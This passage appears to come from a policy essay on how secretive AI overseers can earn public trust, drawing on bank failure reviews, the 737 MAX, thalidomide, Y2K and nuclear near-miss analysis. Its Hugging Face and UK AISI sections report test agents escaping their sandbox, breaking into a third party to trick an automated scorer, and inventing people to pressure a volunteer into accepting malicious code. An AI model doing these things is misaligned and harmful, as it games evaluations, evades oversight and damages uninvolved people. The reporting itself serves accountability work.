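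People in the field reply that it has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to testing models. Anderson faced the same difficulty when he put a former GCHQ director on his team. He dealt with it by choosing people with different backgrounds and publishing who they were, and each of them agreed with the conclusions. An AI reviewer could do the same and also bar its staff from working for a company for some years after reviewing it, though the field is so small that this might leave few people to hire.

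### A weakness nobody will name

In the encryption case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. Two days earlier, the White House had met the signers of the accord and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, repeated with them the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

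The public had reasons to doubt both halves of this account, because AI companies benefit from news that their models are powerful and governments benefit when the public is calm. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The agency said that it too saw no immediate threat.

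The Centre is about as competent as a reviewer can be. Mathematicians at GCHQ invented a form of public-key cryptography, the basis of secure communication online, in the early 1970s, several years before academics published the idea. The Centre has no financial stake in either company. It is less independent of the US government, which briefed it and is Britain's closest intelligence partner. Its public statement does not make clear whether its experts worked through the mathematics themselves or mainly relied on what the Americans told them. Its second opinion is worth much less if they mainly relied on the Americans.

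GCHQ breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may gain from a weakness that stays secret. People have some reason to be suspicious, because after Snowden's leaks the American standards agency withdrew a method for generating random numbers over evidence that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. This history is more relevant to the reassurance that there is no immediate threat, which is a judgement about what attackers know and can do. It gives little reason to doubt that the new weaknesses exist, since an agency that wanted to exploit them would be unlikely to announce them.

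Cleared review is unusually well suited to confirming that the weaknesses exist, because an expert who has the details of a mathematical attack can check whether it works. Once the affected systems have moved to newer standards, the companies could publish the attack, and anyone could check whether the Centre had told the truth. An agency that expects this has a strong reason to be accurate now.

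A reviewer of an AI overseer would have a harder job than the Oversight Board and Anderson, who could study real suspects and real attacks and ask whether other methods would have worked as well. If the overseer kept a model from being released, the reviewer would have no plot involving that model to investigate. She could still read the test results and repeat the tests, which would expose an overseer that delayed models for no reason or barely examined the ones it cleared.

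## The view that legitimacy is earned by answering for failures

A failure usually leaves an investigator much more evidence than a success does. If an overseer clears a model that then causes harm, the investigator has victims, damaged systems and a dated decision to examine, and can ask what the officials knew at the time and what a competent tester would have noticed. On the fourth view of legitimacy, an overseer whose successes the public cannot see should promise in advance to give a full public account of every failure, including the secret records that explain it.

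When a wrong clearance harms people, the officials who were supposed to protect them owe them an explanation, and a promise to answer for failures commits the officials to giving one. The promise is also some evidence, before anything goes wrong, of how careful the overseer is. Suppose a careful overseer expects one humiliating inquiry in twenty years and a careless one expects five. The careless overseer has more to lose by promising, so refusing to promise is a worse sign than refusing to publish test results. But this evidence is weak if careless officials don't know they are careless, or expect to leave before the first inquiry.

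### What the overseer would have to promise

The promise is worth little if the overseer can decide afterwards what counts as a failure. It needs a trigger that the overseer does not control, such as a set number of deaths or amount of damage traced to a model it had cleared.

It also needs an outside investigator. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American aviation crashes. In 1974 Congress voted to separate it from the Department of Transportation, which contains the aviation regulator, so the Board can blame the regulator without blaming its own employer.

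A deadline matters because officials under criticism gain from delay. If the report takes five years, the people responsible will have moved on and few voters will remember why they wanted it.

Finally, the investigator must be able to publish what the overseer wrote in confidence before the failure. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether officials missed the danger or saw it and did nothing. Publishing these records is often safer after the failure, since the developer may have fixed the flaw or withdrawn the model. The investigator could leave out dangerous details, such as how a model helped someone make a pathogen.

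### What happens when a bank fails

American bank supervision already combines everyday secrecy with a promise of this kind. Examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5, and send it private warnings about problems it must fix. Banks generally may not disclose the ratings or the warnings, because news of a bad rating could start a run on a bank the examiners were trying to save. Depositors can see that their bank is open but cannot tell whether the examiners understand its risks.

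When a bank failure costs the federal deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the threshold since 2014, the law requires a material loss review. The inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank has six months from when a loss of that size becomes apparent to establish why the bank failed, assess the agency's supervision and recommend how to prevent another such loss. Inspectors general must also check twice a year whether anything unusual about smaller losses deserves a full review.

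Congress also limited what the agency can withhold from the review, which anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can leave out trade secrets and customers' names, but not passages that reveal internal deliberations or the results of bank examinations. The government relied partly on the protection for internal deliberations when it withheld its AI framework in October, but Congress has already decided that this protection should not apply when a secretive bank supervisor fails.

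Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation first estimated the loss to its fund at about $20 billion, 400 times the threshold. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review on 28 April, along with confidential letters and ratings. In the review, the Fed blamed the bank's managers but also its own supervisors, who had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it roughly tripled in size. When they found problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and the Fed was still preparing an enforcement agreement.

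The Fed published its own secrets and criticized its own staff in seven weeks, which is fast for an agency. But it was investigating itself, and Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led the review. Barr favoured stricter rules, and his review partly blamed the looser rules and less assertive supervision he had inherited. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, called for an independent review that June.

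The material loss review, which the Fed's inspector general completed in September, found that the Fed had not adapted its examinations as the bank grew and should have looked harder at the risk from rising interest rates. This agreement with Barr makes his criticism of the supervisors more credible. The inspector general was not entirely independent either, since the Fed's chair fills that position. Senators from both parties had proposed in March that the president appoint the inspector general instead.

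These reviews have not always changed how supervisors behave. After the 2008 financial crisis, inspectors general repeatedly found that examiners had noticed a bank's problems early but failed to act forcefully. About fifteen years later, the Fed found the same fault in the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. Still, because of the reviews, voters and legislators know that the fault persists, which they could not have learned from confidential ratings.

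### When other regulators stopped deferring

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was much less candid about the Boeing 737 MAX. For decades, regulators elsewhere had largely accepted its approval of American aircraft without repeating its work. In October 2018, a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the plane's software, and most people learned of the estimate only when a congressional committee released it a year later.

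An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing total deaths to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA's acting head still said he had no basis for grounding it, but he reversed that position on 13 March. The FAA cleared a redesigned MAX in November 2020. The European regulator finished its own review before clearing it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023.

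Foreign regulators are better judges of an aviation agency than most passengers are, so losing their deference was serious for the FAA. If the agency had published its estimate in December 2018, it would have faced heavy pressure to ground the aircraft, and the second crash might not have happened.

It is harder to say how much of the lost deference was due to the FAA's secrecy. Two crashes that killed everyone on board would have damaged its reputation even if it had been completely open. The Fed's situation was also easier, because the government protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors and no foreign supervisor had to decide whether to keep trusting the Fed's ratings. The FAA eventually invited nine foreign authorities to join a technical review, which published sharp criticism of the FAA's work in October 2019. By then, several of those authorities had already stopped relying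 on the FAA's judgement.

### Why officials hide mistakes or hold everything back

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how various imagined news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power station. Events that lowered trust generally had a larger effect than events that raised it. Slovic thought this was partly because bad news usually comes as a definite event, such as an accident, while good management rarely produces one. He also thought people find sources of bad news more credible, and that distrust, once established, keeps people from having the experiences that might overcome it.

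Students' reactions to imagined headlines are limited evidence of how a country would react to a real failure. A 2002 study by George Cvetkovich and colleagues also found that people interpret new information in line with the trust they already have. But an official who expects one published failure to undo years of quiet work has a strong reason to keep it secret, even without precise evidence that it would.

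The political scientist Christopher Hood writes in *The Blame Game* (2011) that such officials can change how they present an event, move responsibility to somebody else, or choose policies that expose them to less blame. An AI overseer might present its own mistake as a surprise to the whole industry. It might leave the final decision to the developer and describe its own work as advice. Or it might hold back every doubtful model, which would look responsible even if most of those models were harmless.

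If officials had to explain only the clearances that led to harm, that excess caution would get worse, because needless interventions would never trigger an inquiry. They should therefore have to explain some interventions too. An outside investigator could randomly pick one in five of the models held back each year and publish whether the officials had good grounds for the delay.

Hood has also warned that officials who expect disclosure may stop writing things down. One remedy is to require officials to write down their reasons before each decision, and to punish a missing record more severely than an honest mistake. Another is to keep the investigation separate from liability. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less to fear from helping the Board. Neither remedy should protect an official who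 falsified a test or concealed a known danger.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems on their own from start to finish.

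Hugging Face, the victim, made the attack public on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face did not then know which model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July in a post that credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. On 26 August, it published a technical report with a less flattering account, in which OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and at first nobody connected it to the attack.

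The same report disclosed several missed warnings. Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking tests, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over part of the research system. The responders took it offline and added protections, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

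OpenAI had also asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. Their report shows why an outside investigator is useful. OpenAI first wrote that the agents broke in to get the solutions to their test. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honestly earned.

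But OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. That week covered most of the agents' misbehaviour but left out the weeks when people at OpenAI missed the warnings and the days when they worked out what had happened. The public knows about the omitted periods mainly from OpenAI. Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents.

Publishing a report on the attack did not protect OpenAI from investigation. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in response to the report's findings, complained that the company had redacted important details, and sent 16 questions to be answered by 1 October (Solender and Curi, Axios). California's attorney general opened another investigation in September and sued on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI would probably have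 faced similar investigations if it had published nothing, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack, but companies may conclude that it is safer to say less.

These inquiries were about the developer, not the government's reviewers. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, had just been through the government review that limited its first release in late June. AlgeriaTech, a minor news site, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 8 July that CAISI had cleared a wider release. OpenAI says the events that led to the attack began that same day.

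The clearance may still have been right, since an unreleased research model did most of the damage and GPT-5.6 Sol was running without the safeguards that customers' versions have. But the reviewers may not have known about the warnings of 27 June and 5 July when they cleared the model. If OpenAI had not told them, the voluntary arrangement had a serious gap. If it had, people would want to know why the reviewers were satisfied. No rule required CAISI to explain this or to say whether the reviewers had been told, and it had reportedly been told to stop publishing in June.

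### An overseer that reported on itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a better example a few weeks later. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in ten of the test's 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and found no resulting real-world harm.

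AISI told OpenAI on 3 August that one of OpenAI's models was involved, and OpenAI linked to AISI's public account the next day. AISI admitted there that it had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It also planned an independent review by METR. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers ridiculed AISI for allowing internet access, but that AISI released some of its prompts when OpenAI and Anthropic had not released theirs.

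| | Who decides that there will be an inquiry | Who investigates | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US bank failure** | The law, above a $50 million loss | The supervisor's inspector general | Six months | The review, including confidential supervisory findings |
| **Attack on Hugging Face** | OpenAI, after the victim had gone public | OpenAI, with METR and Redwood covering one week | None | Two reports, with redactions in OpenAI's |
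| **AISI's hacking test** | AISI | AISI, with a METR review planned | None | A technical report and some prompts |

AISI's candour counts in its favour, especially since it published within a week. But AISI chose to publish, and GitHub, the software platform where much of the incident happened, could have revealed it anyway. AISI was also disclosing that it had run a test unsafely, rather than that it had failed to recognize a dangerous model. The incident therefore doesn't show that AISI would be as open about a dangerous ability that its tests had missed.

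### Who has to report what

Covino and colleagues note that no federal rule makes developers report incidents involving their internal models. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, but Covino and colleagues think the Hugging Face attack probably fell below all three thresholds. California's law (SB 53) covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and this attack caused neither. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer would have to submit little more than a summary.

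In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

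Better reports from developers would help an overseer notice its mistakes but would not make it admit them. Congress could require disclosure by adapting the rule for banks. If a model that the government had reviewed broke into someone's systems or caused damage above a set amount, the reviewing agency's inspector general would have six months to publish what the reviewers had known. The Commerce Department and the NSA already have inspectors general. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which the government had reviewed, took part in it.

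### Failures small enough to learn from

Bank supervisors have had many chances to learn from failure. Nearly 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2013, and the insurance fund protected depositors while inspectors general investigated the causes. An AI overseer's first serious failure could be a pandemic that kills millions of people. A thorough report six months later might help the survivors, but it would not undo the harm, and the people most entitled to an explanation would be dead. Promising to explain such a catastrophe afterwards therefore could not justify being careless about the risk of causing one.

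The fourth view therefore works only if the overseer also has to answer for much smaller failures, such as a minor breach by a model it cleared or a dangerous ability that customers discover within a week of release. With a threshold that low, even a good overseer would publish bad news fairly often, and if Slovic is right, each report could lower trust more than a quiet year would raise it. How much one failure should lower confidence depends partly on how many models the overseer has reviewed. The overseer may also learn the wrong lessons from small failures. It could become very good at stopping agents from escaping their tests and still clear a model that behaves well during testing and helps someone build a weapon a year later.

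## What a period without catastrophe can prove

Even if an overseer goes many years without a failure serious enough for anyone to investigate, simple mathematics shows that those years prove little on their own about how well it does its job. Its director could still cite them as evidence of good work, and many people would find that reasonable.

### How much risk a clean record leaves open

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p every year and no year affects another. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. With a yearly risk of 50 per cent, ten quiet years would happen only about once in a thousand tries, so a clean ten-year record is strong evidence against a risk that high. With a yearly risk of 26 per cent, it would happen about 5 per cent of the time, which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

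If the yearly risk of catastrophe is p, the probability of n quiet years is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05, a cut-off statisticians often use, gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly risk of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After ten quiet years the bound is about 26 per cent, or roughly one catastrophe every four years. After fifty years it is about 6 per cent, and it takes about 300 years to fall to 1 per cent.

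If an event has not occurred in n trials and n is large, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its risk is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule because some were claiming their operations had caused no deaths. A surgeon who has operated 100 times without a particular complication cannot rule out a 3 per cent risk of it.

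An overseer could try to improve its record by counting models instead of years. If it cleared 40 models a year for ten years and none caused a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk from any one model would be only about 0.75 per cent. But the public faces 40 such risks every year, which together give an upper bound of 26 per cent a year, the same as counting years does.

The upper bound is the highest risk reasonably consistent with the record, and the true risk may be far lower. The bound is also a poor way to compare overseers. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the same warning about comparing medical interventions. An overseer with twenty years free of catastrophe has an upper bound of 14 per cent, and one with ten has an upper bound of 26 per cent, even if the two are equally safe.

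*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet.

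In December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones objected on an engineers' mailing list that the fleet of 100 cars in Kalra and Paddock's estimate is unrealistically small. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, a test they expected to take 400 years would take 14. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe before allowing it on the roads in large numbers.

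Carmakers can gather evidence faster by testing more cars, but an AI overseer in one country gets only one year of evidence each year. The overseer also has no benchmark like the rate of fatal crashes by human drivers, which Kalra and Paddock could use, because nobody knows how often AI models would cause a catastrophe without an overseer.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) studied a similar problem in software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Some computer systems on passenger aircraft are supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, and they asked what an engineer could conclude from watching such software work perfectly. If she has no other information and the software has run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running that long again without failing. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure,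 she would have to watch it work for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

By the same reasoning, a citizen who knew only that an overseer's first ten years were quiet should think a catastrophe in the next ten as likely as not. That seems too gloomy, because most people know more than that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, since supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting answers.

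But when a conclusion relies on other information, the quiet record contributes less to it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer can test software for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million more without failure. She can do so only if she more or less believed it before the test. Likewise, a supporter and a critic of an AI overseer could watch the same ten quiet years and both reasonably keep roughly the opinions they started with.

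These calculations also overstate what quiet years can prove, because they assume that nothing changes. Strigini acknowledges that this assumption is usually false even for cars. It is clearly false for AI, where an overseer that understood the models of 2026 might not understand those of 2036, in which case a quiet first decade would be weak evidence about the second.

### Telling a good overseer from a useless one

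Suppose an overseer is either effective or useless, and the risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year under an effective overseer and 2 per cent under a useless one. The chance of a year without catastrophe is then 99 per cent under the effective overseer and 98 per cent under the useless one, so each such year multiplies the odds that the overseer is effective by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01.

After ten years without a catastrophe, someone who started with even odds should therefore think there is about a 52.5 per cent chance that the overseer is effective. She would have to wait about 295 years to reach odds of 20 to 1. Even if the alternative to a useless overseer were one that removed the risk entirely, reaching those odds would take about 148 years.

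A public that waited for 295 years without a catastrophe before trusting an overseer would also reject most of the effective ones. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through that period without a catastrophe is only about 5 per cent.

A catastrophe is twice as likely under the useless overseer, so one catastrophe halves the odds that the overseer is effective. This cancels the evidence from about 68 quiet years. However, someone who had good reason to put the odds at 20 to 1 should still put them at 10 to 1 afterwards. A catastrophe alone is only moderate evidence against an overseer, because good overseers sometimes fail too. An inquiry could provide much stronger evidence, for example by finding that officials had read a warning and ignored it.

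The evidence builds up faster when the danger is greater. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent with a useless overseer and 10 per cent with an effective one, it takes about 25 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1, and one catastrophe cancels about six of those years. The number of years needed is roughly three divided by the difference between the two yearly risks. But even the effective overseer has only about a 7 per cent chance of getting through 25 years without a catastrophe. People could learn faster from smaller and more frequent events, which is one reason to look at near misses.

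### When there may have been little danger

The calculation so far has assumed that AI is dangerous enough for a good overseer to make a difference, but people disagree about that too. Suppose we add a third possibility, that the risk is only 0.1 per cent a year whatever the overseer does, and someone starts by thinking all three equally likely. The table shows how likely she should think each one after different histories. Some columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

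| | At the start | After 10 quiet years | After 50 quiet years | After 100 quiet years | After 50 quiet years and then a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Little danger (0.1% a year)** | 33% | 37% | 50% | 64% | 7% |
| **Real danger, effective overseer (1% a year)** | 33% | 33% | 32% | 26% | 42% |
| **Real danger, useless overseer (2% a year)** | 33% | 30% | 19% | 9% | 51% |

Fifty years without a catastrophe should not make her more confident that an effective overseer has been protecting her. They make it less likely that the danger was real and the overseer useless, but nearly all the probability lost by that possibility goes to the view that there was little to prevent. After a hundred such years, she should think it less likely than she did at the start that the danger was real and the overseer effective.

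This is one version of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the danger look exaggerated. The economist Alex Tabarrok describes something similar in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox*. When people believe a warning and act on it, they later give less credit to the person who warned them. His example is a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer as a disaster that never came. It never came partly because a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, cut the use of ozone-destroying chemicals.

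The table shows that part of the paradox is sound reasoning, though it can sound like a simple mistake by ungrateful people. A quiet period is more likely if there was never much danger, so it should make people take that possibility more seriously. The mistake is to treat it as proven, because even after fifty quiet years the calculation gives even odds that the danger was real.

After fifty quiet years, the citizen may reasonably be more doubtful about the danger, but she has almost as much reason as before to keep the overseer. Abolishing it would add one percentage point to the yearly risk if it is effective, and nothing in the other two cases. At the start, when there was a one-in-three chance that it was effective, abolishing it would have added 0.33 percentage points on average, and now it would add 0.32.

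Evidence of danger gathered before a quiet period can change what that period shows. Suppose early tests had convinced her that the chance of the danger being small was only 10 per cent, and that the other two possibilities each had a 45 per cent chance. Fifty quiet years would then raise the chance of an effective overseer from 45 to 51 per cent, so the quiet would now count slightly in the overseer's favour. An overseer that wants credit for a quiet decade therefore has a reason to publish what it can about the danger at the start, so that nobody can later accuse it of inventing the danger.

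### What thalidomide revealed

A comparison group can provide much stronger evidence than a long wait. In September 1960, an American drug company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in other countries were taking for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* reports that she refused to approve the drug because the evidence of its safety was inadequate, even though it was already available in dozens of countries and the company pressed her constantly.

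If every other country had also refused the drug, Kelsey's decision might have looked like a needless delay of a popular medicine. But about a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to rare, severe birth defects. The company then withdrew its American application, according to Global Health NOW. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States.

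The United States had more than three times as many people as West Germany. If American women had taken the drug as widely as German women did, about 8,000 American babies might have been affected. This estimate is rough, and some American women did receive the drug during trials (The World, 2013), but the difference between 17 cases and several thousand is far too large for these complications to explain.

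The comparison was unusually clear because the harm fell mainly on the families of women who took the drug, and the birth defects were normally so rare that doctors noticed clusters of them. But it doesn't show everything about Kelsey's judgement, because she asked for better evidence without knowing that the drug caused birth defects, and the same strictness might have delayed harmless, useful drugs. To judge her standard as a whole, researchers would also have to look at drugs that other countries approved early and that caused no harm.

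### What the Year 2000 problem left unsettled

The Year 2000 problem seems to offer a similar comparison. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Experts feared failures in banking, electricity and telephone networks. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 almost nothing serious happened there or anywhere else.

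Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His best evidence came from those who had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British taskforce advised travellers to avoid the country around the new year, but Italy had no serious failures. Many schools and small businesses that had not prepared also reopened in January with few problems.

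Defenders of the repairs had two replies. The first was that less prepared countries depended less on computers. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, calls this absurd for a country like Italy, and points out that if the usual account was right, countries with older computers should have had worse problems.

The second reply is stronger. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that software companies sent repairs around the world, so the people who had prepared also protected those who had not. An Italian company could use an American repair, whereas Kelsey's refusal did not protect a German family.

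There is good evidence that this happened. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations, reported that the cost of repairing a line of business software fell from one or two dollars in 1996 to a few cents. Countries that started late also knew where the serious problems were, because others had already looked. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) added that many countries had set their computers' clocks back or had extra staff ready to take over by hand.

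Quiggin answers that Australia could have waited and copied other people's repairs, as Italy did. This is fair criticism of Australia's spending, but somebody had to pay for the first repairs before anyone could copy them. He also accepts that a few critical systems needed repair in advance, and he says Italy worked on its critical systems. Italy is therefore a useful comparison for office equipment and ordinary software, but a poor one for the systems whose failure people feared most.

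Some of the apparent quiet was also due to underreporting. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the international centre's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Companies and governments had no incentive to admit to problems they could fix quietly. An AI overseer's quiet years could be misleading in the same way if developers or victims didn't report smaller failures.

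Testing provided the clearest evidence about the risk from embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and factory equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had reduced the forecast to 0.001 per cent. For a factory with 10,000 chips, the expected number of failures fell from at least 200 to probably none. Engineers learned this without waiting to see which countries had trouble in the new year.

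For the rest, the argument never ended. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind, and complained that nobody had seriously evaluated the repairs. Most people wanted to forget about the problem after January 2000, but in 1999 researchers could have chosen similar organizations with different levels of preparation and recorded what happened to each.

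### Whether AI offers a comparison

Suppose an overseer holds back a model that is good at hacking, and six months later a developer in another country releases one that is just as good. The overseer's decision looks right if criminals use the second model to shut down hospitals, and more like a needless intervention if nothing happens. One pair of models proves little, but after fifty pairs an outsider could estimate how often the overseer's warnings were correct. Outsiders could also compare companies within one country if some submitted their models for review and others did not.

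These comparisons would tend to make an overseer look too cautious. A harmless release in December does not show that a release in June would have been harmless. During those six months, hospitals might have fixed the weaknesses that the first model could have exploited, perhaps because the overseer warned them. The second model might also have better safeguards or fewer users.

AI models also cross borders more easily than pills did in 1961. A criminal could use a model released in one country to attack a hospital in another that had refused to release similar models. Protection can spread too, because a developer that fixes a flaw for one overseer will often fix it for customers everywhere. Countries with and without a good overseer could therefore end up with similar results, as with the Year 2000 repairs.

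Secrecy makes the comparison even harder because it hides information outsiders need: which models an overseer held back and when. The overseer could publish this information once similar models were on sale elsewhere, but the current American arrangement does not require it.

Even a complete list would not help with a global catastrophe. Suppose ten countries hold back a model that could help someone create a pandemic, and an eleventh clears a similar one. If somebody then uses the cleared model to create and release a virus, the disease could kill people in all eleven countries, and differences in their death rates would depend more on their hospitals than on their overseers' decisions. Investigators might trace the virus to the model and learn that the eleventh overseer had failed, but the other ten overseers' correct decisions would not have made their citizens any safer.

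If all eleven countries hold back such models and no pandemic follows, no country is left to show what would have happened otherwise. Kelsey's success became visible because other governments made the opposite choice and their citizens suffered for it. An AI overseer can hope for similar evidence about fraud or ordinary hacking, but it should not want any country to risk a pandemic to provide it.

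## Whether tests and near misses can stand in for unseen results

No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. That record proves little by itself, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also point to its count of the times a reactor came closer to an accident than it should have.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed why near misses matter. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and shut off emergency cooling water too early. The reactor was at low power, and they caught the mistake in time. At Three Mile Island, a similar valve stuck open, operators made much the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

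### How the NRC counts near misses

An expert committee had urged the NRC in 1978 to analyse events like the one at Davis-Besse, and after the accident the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do so. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the steps. Plant operators must report certain faults and shutdowns. A national laboratory in Idaho reads the reports and screens out about 85 per cent of them. For most of the rest, an NRC analyst starts with a computer model of that plant, which contains the combinations of failures that could damage the core and the probability of each. The analyst then changes the model to match what happened. If a pump was broken, for example, the analyst sets its probability of failure to 100 per cent.

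For an event such as a power cut, the model then gives the chance that core damage would have followed. For a hidden fault, it gives the amount the fault added to the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a plant had a 1-in-100 chance of losing its main cooling during a year, and had two backup pumps, the first failing once in 50 tries and the second once in 100. The chance of losing all three was 1 in 500,000. If the second pump was broken all year, the chance was 1 in 5,000, and the fault accounts for nearly all of it.

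Anything that reaches one in a million generally counts as a precursor, and anything that reaches one in a thousand counts as "significant" and is reported to Congress. A second analyst and a manager check the work, the plant's operator gets 30 days to comment, and the NRC publishes the analysis. The analysis leaves out security-related events.

Davis-Besse produced one of the highest figures. In March 2002, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel cap on top of the reactor. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through to a lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge. Later that year, the operator found that debris could have blocked part of the emergency cooling system and damaged its pumps. NRC (2004) estimated that together these faults had raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000 over the year before the discovery. When analysts varied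 their main assumptions one at a time, the estimate ranged from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100, so even the lowest was "significant". The NRC published the figure and the range but withheld the detailed analysis because it could have helped terrorists plan an attack. An AI overseer could likewise publish a result and withhold the analysis behind it.

But the figure measured the danger at the plant, not how well the NRC had supervised it. Members of Congress asked their own investigators at GAO to examine the supervision. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the NRC "should have but did not identify or prevent the corrosion". NRC inspectors had seen signs of the leak without realizing what they meant, and the agency had rated the operator a good performer, which led to fewer inspections. The NRC had also let the plant run about six weeks past the date by which it wanted such reactors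 inspected. GAO concluded that the NRC's risk estimate for that decision was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepts. The NRC initially rejected two of GAO's five recommendations, but GAO now lists all five as implemented.

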